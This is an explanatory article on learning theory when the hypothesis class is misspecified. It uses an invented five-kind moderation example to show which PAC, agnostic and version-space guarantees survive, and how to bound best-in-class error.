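# Learning with a misspecified hypothesis class: which guarantees survive when the target lies outside it

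## What a learned rule promises, and what changes when no available rule is right

In machine learning, a hypothesis class is the set of rules from which a learning algorithm may choose. The algorithm's designer fixes this set before seeing any data. It might contain all straight lines across a plane, or all checklists that combine a handful of yes/no conditions. The class is misspecified if it does not contain the correct rule. The algorithm will still return a rule from the class, which may be useful or useless. Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves how many examples a learner needs and how accurate its rule will then be, began with theorems that assume the class contains the correct rule. Later work has examined which of these theorems hold without that assumption.

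Outside textbooks, it is hard to believe that one of the available rules is exactly right. Suppose a company wants software to sort harmful posts from acceptable ones. It collects posts that its moderators have already judged, picks a form of rule, and fits a rule of that form to the judgments. The moderators' line between a threat and a joke is very unlikely to coincide exactly with any rule of that form. What the company can expect from the fitted rule then depends on why no available rule matches the judgments.

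### Examples, rules and errors

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains the standard set-up with a child and a picture book. An adult tells the child whether each picture shows a dog, and the child must then recognise dogs in new pictures. Each picture with its answer is an example, and the answer is its label. The pictures come independently and at random from a population (formally, a probability distribution over everything the learner might meet), and the learner knows nothing about this population in advance. The target is the true labelling that the learner tries to match. A rule's true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same population.

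A learner can't compute a rule's true error without the whole population, but it can compute the share of mistakes the rule makes on a sample. The obvious method, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), is to pick the rule in the class with the fewest mistakes on the sample. When a class contains many bad rules, one may fit the sample by chance, so guarantees for ERM depend on the size of the class. For a finite class, one can count the rules. For an infinite class, theorists use the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) defines as the largest number d of points that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can split the three corners of a triangle in every way, but can't do this for any set of four points.

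The classic guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), comes from a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner returns a rule whose true error is at most ε. The user chooses both numbers, and neither can be zero. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine someone learning to choose papayas on an island where 70% of them are tasty. An unlucky learner could taste only bad ones, conclude that no papaya is tasty, and be wrong about 70% of the fruit. The δ allows for such unlucky samples, and the ε allows for rare cases that any finite sample may leave out.

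A problem is realizable if some rule in the class has zero true error. For realizable problems with a finite class H, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough for ERM to meet the guarantee. With 82 rules and both ε and δ at 5%, that comes to 149 examples, whatever the population.

Servedio presents the assumption that the target belongs to a known class as a promise to the learner, and gives reasons for it. If every label came from a coin toss, no learner could predict anything, so there has to be some regularity to find. And a learner with limited computing time cannot learn targets of unlimited complexity. These are good reasons to suppose that a learnable target is simple in some way, but not that it is simple in the particular way the designer chose.

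### A moderation problem with five kinds of post

In an invented example, a platform's software records four yes/no features of each post: whether it contains violent wording (v), is addressed to a person (a), quotes someone else (q), and discloses a home address (d). Only five kinds of post occur.

| Kind | Features present | Share of posts | Target label | Label under "v and a and not q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
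| K1 | v, a | 6% | harmful | harmful |
| K2 | d | 3% | harmful | harmless (wrong) |
| K3 | v, a, q | 4% | harmless | harmless |
| K4 | v | 7% | harmless | harmless |
| K5 | none | 80% | harmless | harmless |

K1 posts make a plain threat. K2 posts give out somebody's address in neutral words. K3 posts repeat a threat someone else made, perhaps to complain about it. K4 posts contain violent talk aimed at nobody, as in a film review. K5 covers all other posts.

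The available rules are conjunctions, which are lists of conditions that must all hold for a post to count as harmful. Each of the four features can appear as is, appear negated, or be left out, so there are 3^4 = 81 conjunctions, including the empty list, which labels every post harmful. Adding the rule "never harmful" brings the total to 82.

The VC dimension of this class is 4. Four posts that each have a different single feature can be labelled in all 16 ways, because a rule can mark any selection of them harmless by negating the features of that selection. No set of five posts can be labelled in every possible way. That would require, for each post, a condition that fails on that post and holds on the other four, and four features cannot supply five such conditions.

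None of the 82 rules is right. A correct rule would have to label both K1 and K2 harmful, so it could contain only conditions that both satisfy. K1 and K2 differ on v, a and d, and share only the fact that neither quotes anyone. The only candidates are therefore "not q" and the empty list, and both wrongly label K5, which makes up four-fifths of the platform, as harmful. The target, "(v and a and not q) or d", is an "or" of two conjunctions, a form called disjunctive normal form (DNF), but the rule language allows only one conjunction.

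A single conjunction that catches K1 but lets K2 through errs on at least 3% of posts. One that catches K2 but lets K1 through errs on at least 6%, and one that catches neither errs on at least 9%. The rule "v and a and not q" achieves the 3%, since it mislabels only K2. Three other rules tie with it: "a and not q", "v and a and not q and not d", and "a and not q and not d". All four give the same label to every post that occurs on the platform. They would differ only on posts that do not occur, such as a threat that includes the victim's address.

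The lowest true error of any rule in the class is the best-in-class error, written L*. In this problem L* is 3%.

True error measures the share of posts a rule gets wrong, regardless of which posts they are, so the 3% figure can sound more harmless than it is. All of that error comes from posts that disclose an address. The best available rule misses every one of them, and they make up a third of all harmful posts. Even "never harmful", a rule that does no moderation, has a true error of only 9%.

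The VC dimension also doesn't show whether the class contains a correct rule. The class can label at least one set of four posts in every possible way, yet no rule in it labels the three posts K1, K2 and K5 correctly. Someone who ignored the proviso and used the PAC formula to find how many examples would give 1% error with 95% confidence would get 741. But every rule in the class has a true error of at least 3%, no matter how many examples are used.

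### Why nothing fits

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) observe in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that real labels may be noisy, inconsistent with one another, or follow a relationship that the chosen class cannot represent. The platform as described has only the third problem. The moderators agree and the four features determine every label, but the allowed form of rule cannot express how. Two small changes to the example introduce the other two problems.

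Suppose first that the moderators disagree about quoted threats and mark a random quarter of K3 posts as harmful. No rule can predict which quarter. The best label for a K3 post is still "harmless", but it is now wrong on 1% of all posts. "v and a and not q" remains the best conjunction, with an error of 4%.

Suppose now that the moderators agree again, but the software does not record home addresses. K2 and K5 then look the same, because neither has violent wording, an addressee or a quotation. Together they make up 83% of all posts, and the harmful ones among them make up 3% of all posts. Kearns and Schapire, in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, give the similar example of weather prediction, where the available measurements do not settle the outcome, so the same input can have either label. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make the same point with two papayas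 of equal colour and softness, only one of which tastes good.

To the learner, a missing feature looks just like noise. The company can tell them apart by sending the same posts to the moderators a second time. Some labels would change if the moderators disagreed at random, but all would stay the same if the only problem were a missing feature, because the moderators read the whole post, including the address that the software doesn't receive.

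The best conjunction on the three remaining features is still "v and a and not q", and L* is still 3%. With only v, a and q on record, no rule of any form can do better than 3%, so allowing an "or" would not help here, whereas in the original problem it would remove the entire error. The class is therefore misspecified in the original problem but, strictly speaking, not in this one. The problem is no longer realizable, since no rule has zero error, but the class does contain the best classifier that the recorded features permit.

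### Splitting the error

The classifier that predicts, for each combination of features, whichever label is more frequent there is the Bayes optimal classifier. No other classifier on the same features has a lower true error. Its own error, the Bayes error, is the unavoidable part. The approximation error of a class is L* minus the Bayes error: what the user pays for the limits of the rule language. There is a further cost because the learner sees only a sample and may fail to pick the best rule in the class. This is the estimation error, the true error of the learned rule minus L*. The three parts add up to the whole:

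true error = Bayes error + approximation error + estimation error

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) defines the last two terms in the same way but uses "excess error" for their sum, the distance from the Bayes error. When the subject is a guarantee relative to a class, "excess error" means the distance from L*, which is the estimation error alone. Readers have to check which baseline a bound on "excess error" uses, because L* can be far from the Bayes error when the class is badly misspecified.

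For the three versions of the platform, the parts that do not depend on the sample are these:

| Version | Bayes error | Approximation error | L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Moderators split over K3 | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Home addresses not on record | 3% | 0% | 3% |

More data of the same kind reduce only the estimation error. *KKL Observer Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Physics-Informed Learning* (2025) applies the same split to a problem in control engineering. It describes the approximation error as deterministic and independent of the amount of data, and the estimation error as random because it depends on which sample the learner gets.

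On the original platform, a sample of 20 posts has a 44% chance of containing no K3 post (0.96 to the power of 20). The rules "v and a and not q" and "v and a" then have the same error on the sample. If ERM returns the shorter one, the true error is 7%, of which 4 points are estimation error. At 100 posts, the chance of seeing no K3 post is below 2%. If disclosed addresses outnumber plain threats in the sample, ERM will return the rule "d", which catches the addresses but misses the threats and has a true error of 6%. This also becomes less likely as the sample grows, and with enough posts ERM returns one of the four best rules. The true error then stays at 3% however many more posts the moderators label.

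How the company should spend its money depends on the cause of the 3%. If it is approximation error, the company should use a richer rule language. If a feature is missing, it should record more about each post. If the moderators are inconsistent, it should probably rewrite their instructions. L* alone is not enough to identify the cause, as the first and last rows of the table show. We can see the split on the invented platform because the whole population fits in five lines. In practice the Bayes error is unknown, because it depends on a distribution that the learner sees only through samples.

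A richer language also has a drawback. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) notes that as the class grows, the approximation error can only fall, but the estimation error may rise, because the best rule in a larger class is harder to find with limited data. A company with few labelled posts may therefore do better with a class that it knows to be wrong.

### A promise relative to the class

Without realizability, a learner can no longer guarantee a true error of at most ε, because no rule in the class has a true error below L*. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain that no algorithm can guarantee an error close to the Bayes error for every population either, without prior assumptions about how the data arise. A learner can still guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that its rule has a true error of at most L* + ε. This agnostic guarantee requires no assumptions about where the labels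 come from, and it generally takes more examples than the realizable one.

The name "agnostic learning" comes from *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994). They chose a word whose root means "not known" because the designer of a learning algorithm may have no prior knowledge about the target. They built on a more general model that David Haussler published in 1992, which drew on statistical decision theory. Haussler had studied how many examples such a learner needs, and Kearns and colleagues asked whether it can finish in a reasonable time. They warned on the first page that if the target is too complex, even the best approximation in the class may be seriously wrong.

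*Agnostic Learning*, an overview of the field, notes that the same setting can also be viewed as learning with arbitrary or even adversarial noise. On the platform, this means pretending that "v and a and not q" is the truth and that an opponent has flipped the label of every K2 post. The mathematics is the same in both views, but they differ on whether the rule or the moderators are wrong. If the K2 labels are noise, the rule is correct and the moderators are mistaken about 3% of posts. If the rule language is too weak, the moderators are correct, and the rule lets through every post that gives away a home address. An agnostic guarantee with ε at 1% limits the true error on the original platform to at most 4%, and that rule is within the limit.

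## Learning by elimination, and which of its guarantees need a correct rule

The most direct way to learn from a labelled example is to discard every rule that gets it wrong. If one of the rules is right, it always survives, and after enough examples it may be the only one left. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, turned this idea into an algorithm called candidate elimination, which keeps track of the version space, the set of rules that agree with every example seen so far. He applied it to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy.

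If the class contains a correct rule, a rule that has survived enough random examples is probably accurate. A label on which all surviving rules agree is certainly right, and if only one rule survives, it is the target. If the class contains no correct rule, only the guarantee about accuracy still holds, and there may be no surviving rule for it to apply to.

### The two boundaries

On the moderation platform, a computer could list all 82 rules and cross them off. With 30 features there would be about 206 trillion rules of the same form, so the learner needs a shorter description of the rules that remain. Mitchell based one on an ordering of the rules by generality. A rule is more general than another if it flags (labels harmful) every post that the other flags. "v and a" is more general than "v and a and not q", because dropping a condition can only add to the posts a rule flags. "Never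 harmful" is the most specific rule, and the empty list of conditions, "always harmful", is the most general. In many pairs, such as "v" and "d", neither rule is more general than the other.

The learner stores only the two boundaries of the version space. The specific boundary, S, contains the surviving rules that have no more specific survivor, and the general boundary, G, contains those that have no more general survivor. These boundaries determine the whole version space. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Version-Space Learning*, gives the result that a rule survives exactly when it lies between some member of S and some member of G. Any rule at least as general as a member of S flags all the harmful examples, and any rule at least as specific as a member of G lets all the harmless ones through.

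At the start, S contains only "never harmful" and G only "always harmful". When a harmful post arrives, the learner removes from G every rule that lets it through. It then takes each rule in S that lets the post through and loosens it just enough to flag the post. For a conjunction, that means removing the conditions that the post fails. ("Never harmful" has no conditions to remove, so the learner replaces it with a full description of the post.) A loosened rule stays in S only if some rule in G is still at least as general.

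When a harmless post arrives, the learner removes from S every rule that flags it. It then tightens each rule in G that flags the post by adding one condition that the post fails. The condition must come from the rule in S, since any other would exclude a harmful post already seen. If several conditions qualify, the learner adds a new rule to G for each, then drops any that is more specific than another rule in G.

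Suppose the platform's first three labelled posts are one K1, one K3 and one K4.

| Post | Label | S | G | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | never harmful | always harmful | 82 |
| K1 (v, a) | harmful | v and a and not q and not d | always harmful | 16 |
| K3 (v, a, q) | harmless | v and a and not q and not d | not q | 8 |
| K4 (v) | harmless | v and a and not q and not d | a and not q | 4 |

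After K1, the rule in S flags only posts exactly like K1. Any of its four conditions may be unnecessary, which leaves 16 possible rules. K3 fails only the condition "not q", and K4 fails only "a", so every surviving rule must include both. The four rules that remain are the best four in the class.

G can grow temporarily. If a K5 post had come right after K1, it would have failed both "v" and "a", and G would have held both rules. K3 and K4 would then have turned "v" into "v and a and not q", which the learner would have dropped because "a and not q" is more general. The order of the posts changes the intermediate version spaces but not the final one. For conjunctions, only G can branch in this way, because S never holds more than one rule, as Aineto and Scala (2024) point out in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*.

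### How accurate a surviving rule is

*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, gives a short proof of the bound for finite classes that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use. A rule is bad if its true error is above ε. A bad rule labels a random post correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, so if m posts are drawn independently, it labels all m correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.

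The class contains at most |H| bad rules. The probability that at least one of them fits all m posts is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most

|H| (1 − ε)^m ≤ |H| e^(−εm).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that is consistent with m random examples has a true error of at most

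(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For the platform's 82 rules, an error of 2% and a confidence of 95%, the sum in the numerator is 4.41 + 3.00, and dividing by 0.02 gives 371 labels. A single rule with a true error of 2% has about one chance in 1,800 of fitting 371 random posts. With 82 such rules, the chance that at least one fits them all is below 5%. The bound is slightly loose because it replaces a power with a slightly larger exponential. Using the power itself gives 367 labels.

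The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so a very large class can still be learnable. For conjunctions over 30 features, 752 examples are enough for an error of 5% with 99% confidence, according to the textbook. If the class contains every possible way of labelling posts by those features, the number rises to about 14.9 billion, roughly 14 times the number of different posts that 30 yes/no features can describe.

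For an infinite class, the bound uses the VC dimension d instead of |H|. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, traces the general result to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and by Blumer and colleagues in 1989. Up to a constant factor, any consistent rule has a true error of at most

(d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. When the other terms are fixed, the error falls in the order of d ln(m/d)/m. For the 82 conjunctions it is better to count rules. At 371 posts, d ln(m/d) is about 18, while ln 82 is 4.4.

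No learner can do better than (d + ln(1/δ))/m, again up to a constant, for every population and every target in the class. The two expressions differ by the factor ln(m/d), and Hanneke's article is mostly about when that factor can be removed. It can be removed for the Closure algorithm on any class that is closed under intersection. Conjunctions are closed under intersection because the posts that satisfy both of two lists are exactly those that satisfy the combined list. On conjunctions, the Closure algorithm returns the rule in S.

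### The accuracy bound without a correct rule

The proof for finite classes assumes that the posts are independent draws from one population, and that each rule has a fixed probability of mislabelling a post from it. It does not assume that one of the rules is right, so the same inequality holds whether the labels come from a disjunction, from moderators who disagree, or from a coin toss.

The bound therefore holds on the original platform. But L* is 3% there, so with ε at 2% all 82 rules are bad. The same inequality then gives a probability of at least 95% that no rule in the class fits all 371 random posts. The theorem about consistent rules is still true, but the company almost certainly has no consistent rule to apply it to. Realizability guaranteed that one would exist, because a correct rule fits every correctly labelled sample.

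Hanneke states the VC bound for a target inside the class, but the basic form of the bound doesn't need that assumption either. The standard proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size and counts the ways the class can label the two together, a count that doesn't depend on the true labels.

The sharper result for the Closure algorithm does need the target to be in the class. If the target is a conjunction, the rule in S is always at least as strict as the target. It can err only by letting harmful posts through, and each time the learner loosens it, it lets fewer of them through. Hanneke's argument relies on the region of error shrinking like this, but on the platform the region can grow. After a K1 post, the rule in S is wrong only about K2, which is 3% of posts. If a correctly labelled K2 post comes next, the learner strikes out the three conditions that K2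 fails and is left with "not q". That rule flags every K4 and K5 post, so the true error rises from 3% to 87%.

Candidate elimination would detect the problem at the next K4 or K5 post, but a simpler learner, Find-S, would not. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, describes Find-S, which keeps only the most specific rule and ignores every harmless example. The chapter shows that ignoring these examples is safe as long as the class contains the target and the labels are correct. The target is then at least as general as the current rule and never flags a harmless post, so the current rule can't flag one either. On the platform, Find-S reaches "not q" once it has seen a K1 and a K2 post, and it keeps that rule no matter how many K5 posts the moderators label harmless. The rule "never harmful", which has a true error of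 9%, would be far better for the company.

### Unanimous and wrong

If the class contains the target, elimination never removes it. So when all the surviving rules give a new post the same label, that label is correct. This holds for any number of examples, even if an opponent picked them, but only if the class contains a correct rule. The accuracy bound doesn't require a correct rule, but it does require random examples.

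After one post each of kinds K1, K3 and K4, the survivors are the four best conjunctions, which agree on every kind of post that occurs on the platform. All four label K2 harmless, but the moderators would label it harmful. Every survivor mislabels 3% of posts, yet the disagreement region (the posts on which the survivors differ) has probability zero.

The agreement about K2 comes from the form of the rules. None of the three posts disclosed an address, so they provide no evidence about posts that do. If the learner had started with all 65,536 possible labellings of the 16 combinations of features, 8,192 would remain after the same three posts, and exactly half of them would flag K2. The textbook on computational agents uses the term language bias for what a learner concludes only because it can't express the alternatives. A learner needs some such bias to generalise from its examples, because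 one that admits every labelling never gets a unanimous answer about a combination it hasn't seen.

The mistake is easier to see if the same predictions are computed another way. Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, replace the boundary sets with a test of whether any rule in the class fits a given set of labelled data, partly because the boundary sets for some classes are exponentially large or infinite. To predict a label for K2, the learner adds K2 to its three examples as harmful and runs the test, then does the same with K2 as harmless. No conjunction fits with K2 as harmful and four fit with K2 as harmless, so the learner predicts "harmless". Ruling out a label because no rule in the class allows it is valid only if the class contains the target.

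A learner that asked the moderators only about posts on which the surviving rules disagree would never ask about K2. Some of Hanneke's refined error bounds also depend on the surviving rules being correct wherever they all agree, because the bounds use the size of the disagreement region to limit the error of a consistent rule.

Waiting until only one rule is left is no safer. If the first three posts are a K1, a K2 and a K3, then K1 and K2 together leave only "not q" and "always harmful", and K3 eliminates "always harmful". The boundaries S and G now both consist of the single rule "not q". If the class contained a correct rule, the remaining rule would be the target, but here it mislabels 87% of posts.

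The two boundaries are also useful in planning, where a mistake can lead a machine to attempt something impossible. Aineto and Scala learn action models, which describe when an agent can take an action and what the action changes. They build a cautious model from the specific boundary and an optimistic one from the general boundary. An agent that follows the cautious model never takes an action that the true model forbids, though it may miss plans that would work. The optimistic model includes a workable plan whenever one exists, but may also include plans that fail. Aineto and Scala assume that the true conditions for each action form a conjunction.

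That assumption matters most for the cautious model. For example, a door might open with either a key or a code. If the learner sees one success with the key alone and one with the code alone, it eliminates both conditions, because neither was present both times. The model then lets the agent try the door with neither. A failed attempt would expose the error, but preventing such attempts was the model's purpose.

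### How the version space empties

On the platform, the version space becomes empty once the sample contains a K1 post, a K2 post and either a K4 or a K5 post, because the only two rules that flag both K1 and K2 also flag K4 and K5. If any of these three requirements is unmet, at least one rule remains. The four best conjunctions fit any sample without K2 posts, the rule "d" fits any sample without K1 posts, and "not q" fits any sample of only K1, K2 and K3 posts.

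If a K2 post arrives after the K1, K3 and K4 posts in the table, both boundary sets become empty. The post is harmful, but the only rule in G, "a and not q", lets it through, so the learner removes that rule. The learner then loosens the rule in S to "not q", but discards it too because G no longer contains a rule at least as general. On random posts this eventually happens, because all the kinds involved keep appearing.

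The textbook on computational agents gives a similar case of a user choosing articles to read. After five examples, the learner has concluded that the user reads only crime articles. If the user then reads a music article that isn't about crime, the version space becomes empty, and the textbook infers that the target is outside the class. But the textbook also warns that a single mislabelled example can have the same effect. If a moderator marks one K1 post harmful and another harmless, no rule fits both labels, even if the class contains the target. An empty version space therefore proves that no rule in the class fits all the labels, but not whether the rule language or a label is at fault.

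### Tolerating some inconsistency

Once the version space is empty, candidate elimination has no rule to return. It discards a rule after a single mistake, so it has discarded the four rules with a true error of 3% along with "always harmful", whose true error is 91%.

The obvious repair is to allow rules that fail to fit a few examples. Hong and Tseng (1997), in *A Generalized Version Space Learning Algorithm for Noisy and Uncertain Data*, credit Mitchell's 1978 doctoral thesis with a method that keeps multiple version spaces. The learner maintains one pair of boundary sets for the rules that fit all the examples, another for those that fit all but one, and so on up to a limit fixed in advance. When the strictest version space is empty, the learner uses the next strictest.

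After a K1, a K3, a K4 and a K2 post, allowing each rule one mistake restores the four best conjunctions, along with 13 other rules. One of these is "not v", which has a true error of 86%. More posts would soon eliminate "not v", because it is wrong about every K5 post. But the four best rules are wrong about every K2 post, or about three posts in every hundred, so even a limit of ten mistakes would eliminate them after a few hundred posts. A fixed limit suits a small data set with a few errors in it. When the rule language is wrong, even the best rules make mistakes in proportion to the sample size, so any fixed limit eventually eliminates them.

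Hirsh's *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* limits how far off an example may be, rather than how many examples may be off. Data have bounded inconsistency if a small change to the description of any bad example would turn it into a good one. For instance, a flower's petal might be recorded as a millimetre too long. The learner therefore also keeps rules that miss an example by only a small amount.

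The method uses a generalization of Mitchell's algorithm that Hirsh describes in *Incremental Version-Space Merging*. For each new piece of information, the learner forms a set of acceptable rules and intersects it with the current version space. The set can include rules that do not fit the example exactly, as long as boundary sets can represent the set. If a measurement may be slightly off, the acceptable rules are those that fit the recorded example or one close to it.

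This works less well with yes/no features, where the smallest possible change is to flip one feature. Suppose the learner accepts a rule if it fits a post either as recorded or with one feature flipped. If a conjunction with at least one condition wrongly flags a post, then after flipping a feature named in the conjunction, the rule no longer flags it, so the learner accepts the rule. Harmless posts can therefore eliminate only "always harmful". The version space never empties, but "not q", with its 87% error, is never eliminated either.

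Even with finer measurements, Hirsh's assumption is about errors in the data. The K2 posts have no such errors, because the software recorded their features correctly and the moderators labelled them correctly.

Hong and Tseng object that Hirsh's method requires a known bound on the inconsistency, and propose one that does not. Their learner keeps a fixed number of candidates in S and in G, chosen by a score. The score combines the number of positive examples that a candidate includes with the number of negative examples that one excludes, and the user sets the weight of each number. If all the weight is on harmful posts, no rule on the platform scores higher than "not q", which flags all of them. If the weights are equal and the same rule is in both sets, the score is half the number of examples that the rule gets right, so the learner looks for the rule with the fewest mistakes, as ERM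 does.

Hong and Tseng tested the method on measurements of 150 irises from three species, with 100 random splits of the data. The average accuracy was 96%, the same as they report for Hirsh's method. It was 100% for one species and 94% for each of the other two. These figures come from a single, fairly easy data set, and the method has no bound on true error. Because the learner keeps only a limited number of candidates, it can also discard a rule early on that would have ended with the fewest mistakes. Hong and Tseng acknowledge this and note that keeping more candidates makes it less likely but takes more computing time.

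## Testing whether the rule language can fit the data

A company that fits a conjunction to its moderators' judgments has to infer from labelled posts whether a correct conjunction exists. Inconsistent moderators, a missing feature and a weak rule language can all produce the same error, so the company needs to establish first whether any conjunction fits the data and, if none does, why.

### How long a misfit can stay hidden

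The cheapest sign of misfit is an empty version space, which on the platform takes a K1 post, a K2 post and a K4 or K5 post. K4 and K5 together make up 87% of posts, so in practice the learner is waiting for a K1 and a K2. The probability that n random posts contain both is

1 − 0.94^n − 0.97^n + 0.91^n.

The version space empties after 39 posts on average. The probability that it is empty is about 95% after 100 posts, but only 50% after 30. There is a 40% chance that no K2 post has appeared in the first 30, in which case the learner still has a rule that fits them all and sees no sign that the rule language is misspecified.

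The wait depends mostly on the rarest kind of post involved. The company needs about 3/p posts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one post of a kind that makes up a share p of the total. If 3 posts in 1,000 disclosed an address, it would need about 1,000 posts. A rarer kind adds less to the true error but may still do the most harm.

In *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction*, Kumar and Kargaran (2026) describe the same difficulty for predictors that output a number. They split a sample into small blocks and compute the smallest error any allowed predictor can achieve on each one. In one of their examples, two rare inputs have targets too far apart for any allowed predictor to match both. If each input has a probability of 1%, the error computed from blocks of ten observations is on average only about a tenth of the unavoidable error, because most blocks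 don't contain both inputs.

When the version space empties, L* must be above zero, since a rule with zero true error would have survived. But one mislabelled post in a million could have emptied it, so the company still needs to know how large L* is.

### A lower bound on the best-in-class error

Once the version space is empty, the learner can still find the smallest training error in the class, which is the lowest share of mistakes any rule makes on the sample. Because the learner picks this minimum after seeing the sample, it tends to underestimate L*, which makes it useful for a lower bound on L*.

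Let h* be a rule with true error L*. Nobody knows which rule this is, but it doesn't depend on the sample. Its training error is therefore an average of n independent outcomes, each either 0 or 1, with mean L*. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average strays from its mean, gives

P(training error of h* ≥ L* + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The smallest training error in the class can't exceed the training error of h*. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

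L* ≥ smallest training error − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 labels, a smallest training error of 3% and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is 1.2 points, so L* is at least 1.8%.

The bound contains neither |H| nor the VC dimension. A guarantee for the learned rule must allow for every bad rule that might fit the sample by luck, so it loosens as the class grows. This bound can fail only if h* does unusually badly on the sample. If some other rule does unusually well, the smallest training error falls and the bound becomes weaker but remains true.

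Kumar and Kargaran prove a sharper version for squared error, and the proof works for any bounded loss, including a count of mistakes. If q is the smallest training error, their lower bound is the smallest p for which

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

The gain is considerable when errors are rare. These are the two bounds at 95% confidence when the smallest training error is 3%:

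| Labels | Hoeffding bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | none | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Both bounds require the company to fix the class before it sees these labels. They also require the true minimum training error in the class, or a number known to be below it. The training error of the rule the software found isn't enough, because the software may have missed a better rule. The company can find the minimum by trying every rule when there are 82, but not when there are 206 trillion.

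One way around this is to add up mistakes over separate groups of examples, as Kumar and Kargaran do for squared error. Suppose the 10,000 posts include 300 of kind K2. The company matches each with its own K1 post and K5 post. No conjunction fits all three posts in a group, so every rule makes at least one mistake per group, or at least 300 in total. To check a group, the company keeps the conditions that both harmful posts satisfy. If the harmless post satisfies them too, no conjunction fits. This check is quick with any number of features.

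The method fails for very large classes. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, studied models flexible enough to make no mistakes on their training data, for which the smallest training error is zero and the bound is useless. They asked whether some cleverer bound could still be positive. Suppose the class can always fit N examples perfectly. They prove that any lower bound that is valid at 95% confidence for every population is positive with probability at most

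5% + n²/(2N).

With 10,000 labels and a class that can fit a billion posts, that is 10%. A procedure that ignored the data and reported a misfit at random 5% of the time would also be valid, so a valid procedure can do only slightly better than random guessing.

The n² comes from the chance of drawing the same post twice. Imagine a population of only N posts, where one rule in the class labels every post correctly. A sample of n posts from it looks like a sample from the real population unless a post repeats, and the chance of a repeat is at most n²/(2N). A procedure that often reported a misfit on the real population would therefore also report one on the imaginary population, where there is none. When N lies between n and n², whether a positive bound is possible depends on the class. Müller and colleagues show that it is possible for functions that take a limited number of values, but essentially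 impossible under broad conditions for linear functions with many more coefficients than examples.

An upper bound on L* is easier to get, because the true error of any single rule is one. The company can train on 5,000 posts and test the learned rule on the other 5,000. If the rule errs on 3% of the test posts, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true error at 4.7%, and the sharper inequality bounds it at 3.6%. Combined with the lower bound of 2.6%, this puts the learned rule within about one percentage point of the best conjunction, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. More posts of the same kind could therefore reduce its error by at most about one point. Müller and colleagues note that if the two bounds were far apart, collecting more data might be enough.

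### What a positive bound leaves open

The bound doesn't identify the cause of the error. The original platform and the version without recorded addresses have the same L*, so samples from the two would give the same bounds.

Kumar and Kargaran note the same limit on their bound for squared error. They also split the part that corresponds to the Bayes error into uncertainty that remains even with the full input and information lost when the software reduces the input to features.

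### Labelling the same posts again

To measure inconsistency, the company can send a random sample of posts to a second moderator who doesn't see the first label. If moderators mark a random quarter of K3 posts as harmful, two independent labels for a K3 post differ with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. These disagreements amount to 1.5% of all posts, but the unavoidable error for any classifier is only 1%. In general, if a post's less likely label has probability m, two moderators disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), which is between m and 2m. The unavoidable error from inconsistency is therefore between half the disagreement rate and the full rate.

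*TamilEOT* (2026) gives an example from speech data, where the task is to tell whether a caller has finished speaking. The labels were estimated to be about 97.1% accurate, while the best model reached 86.13%. Label errors could therefore explain only about 3 of the model's 14 points of error. The estimate comes from one listener who checked 197 clips, and three of the listener's verdicts turned out to be wrong.

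Disagreement is harder to measure when each item has only a few labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports that at least about a third of the error on GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled for emotion, is irreducible. But this share depends heavily on the estimator. For one model with an error of 38%, the irreducible share of that error was 39% with one estimator and about 100% with another.

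Disagreement can also be systematic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the effects of the item, the annotator and the setting, and allows the "true" label to differ between annotators on subjective matters such as hate speech. If one moderator in four always flags quoted threats, the moderators disagree about policy, and the company can settle the dispute by clarifying the policy. It can detect such patterns by comparing moderators' labels with one another's and with their own earlier labels.

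Relabelling can't reveal a mistake that every moderator makes, because moderators who misread the policy in the same way still agree. The same applies to a language model used as a cheap second moderator. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated judgments of the same item were strongly correlated in every setting it examined, so ten matching answers from a model are much weaker evidence than ten independent votes. The study covered only 250 items and seven models.

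### Looking for identical features with opposite labels

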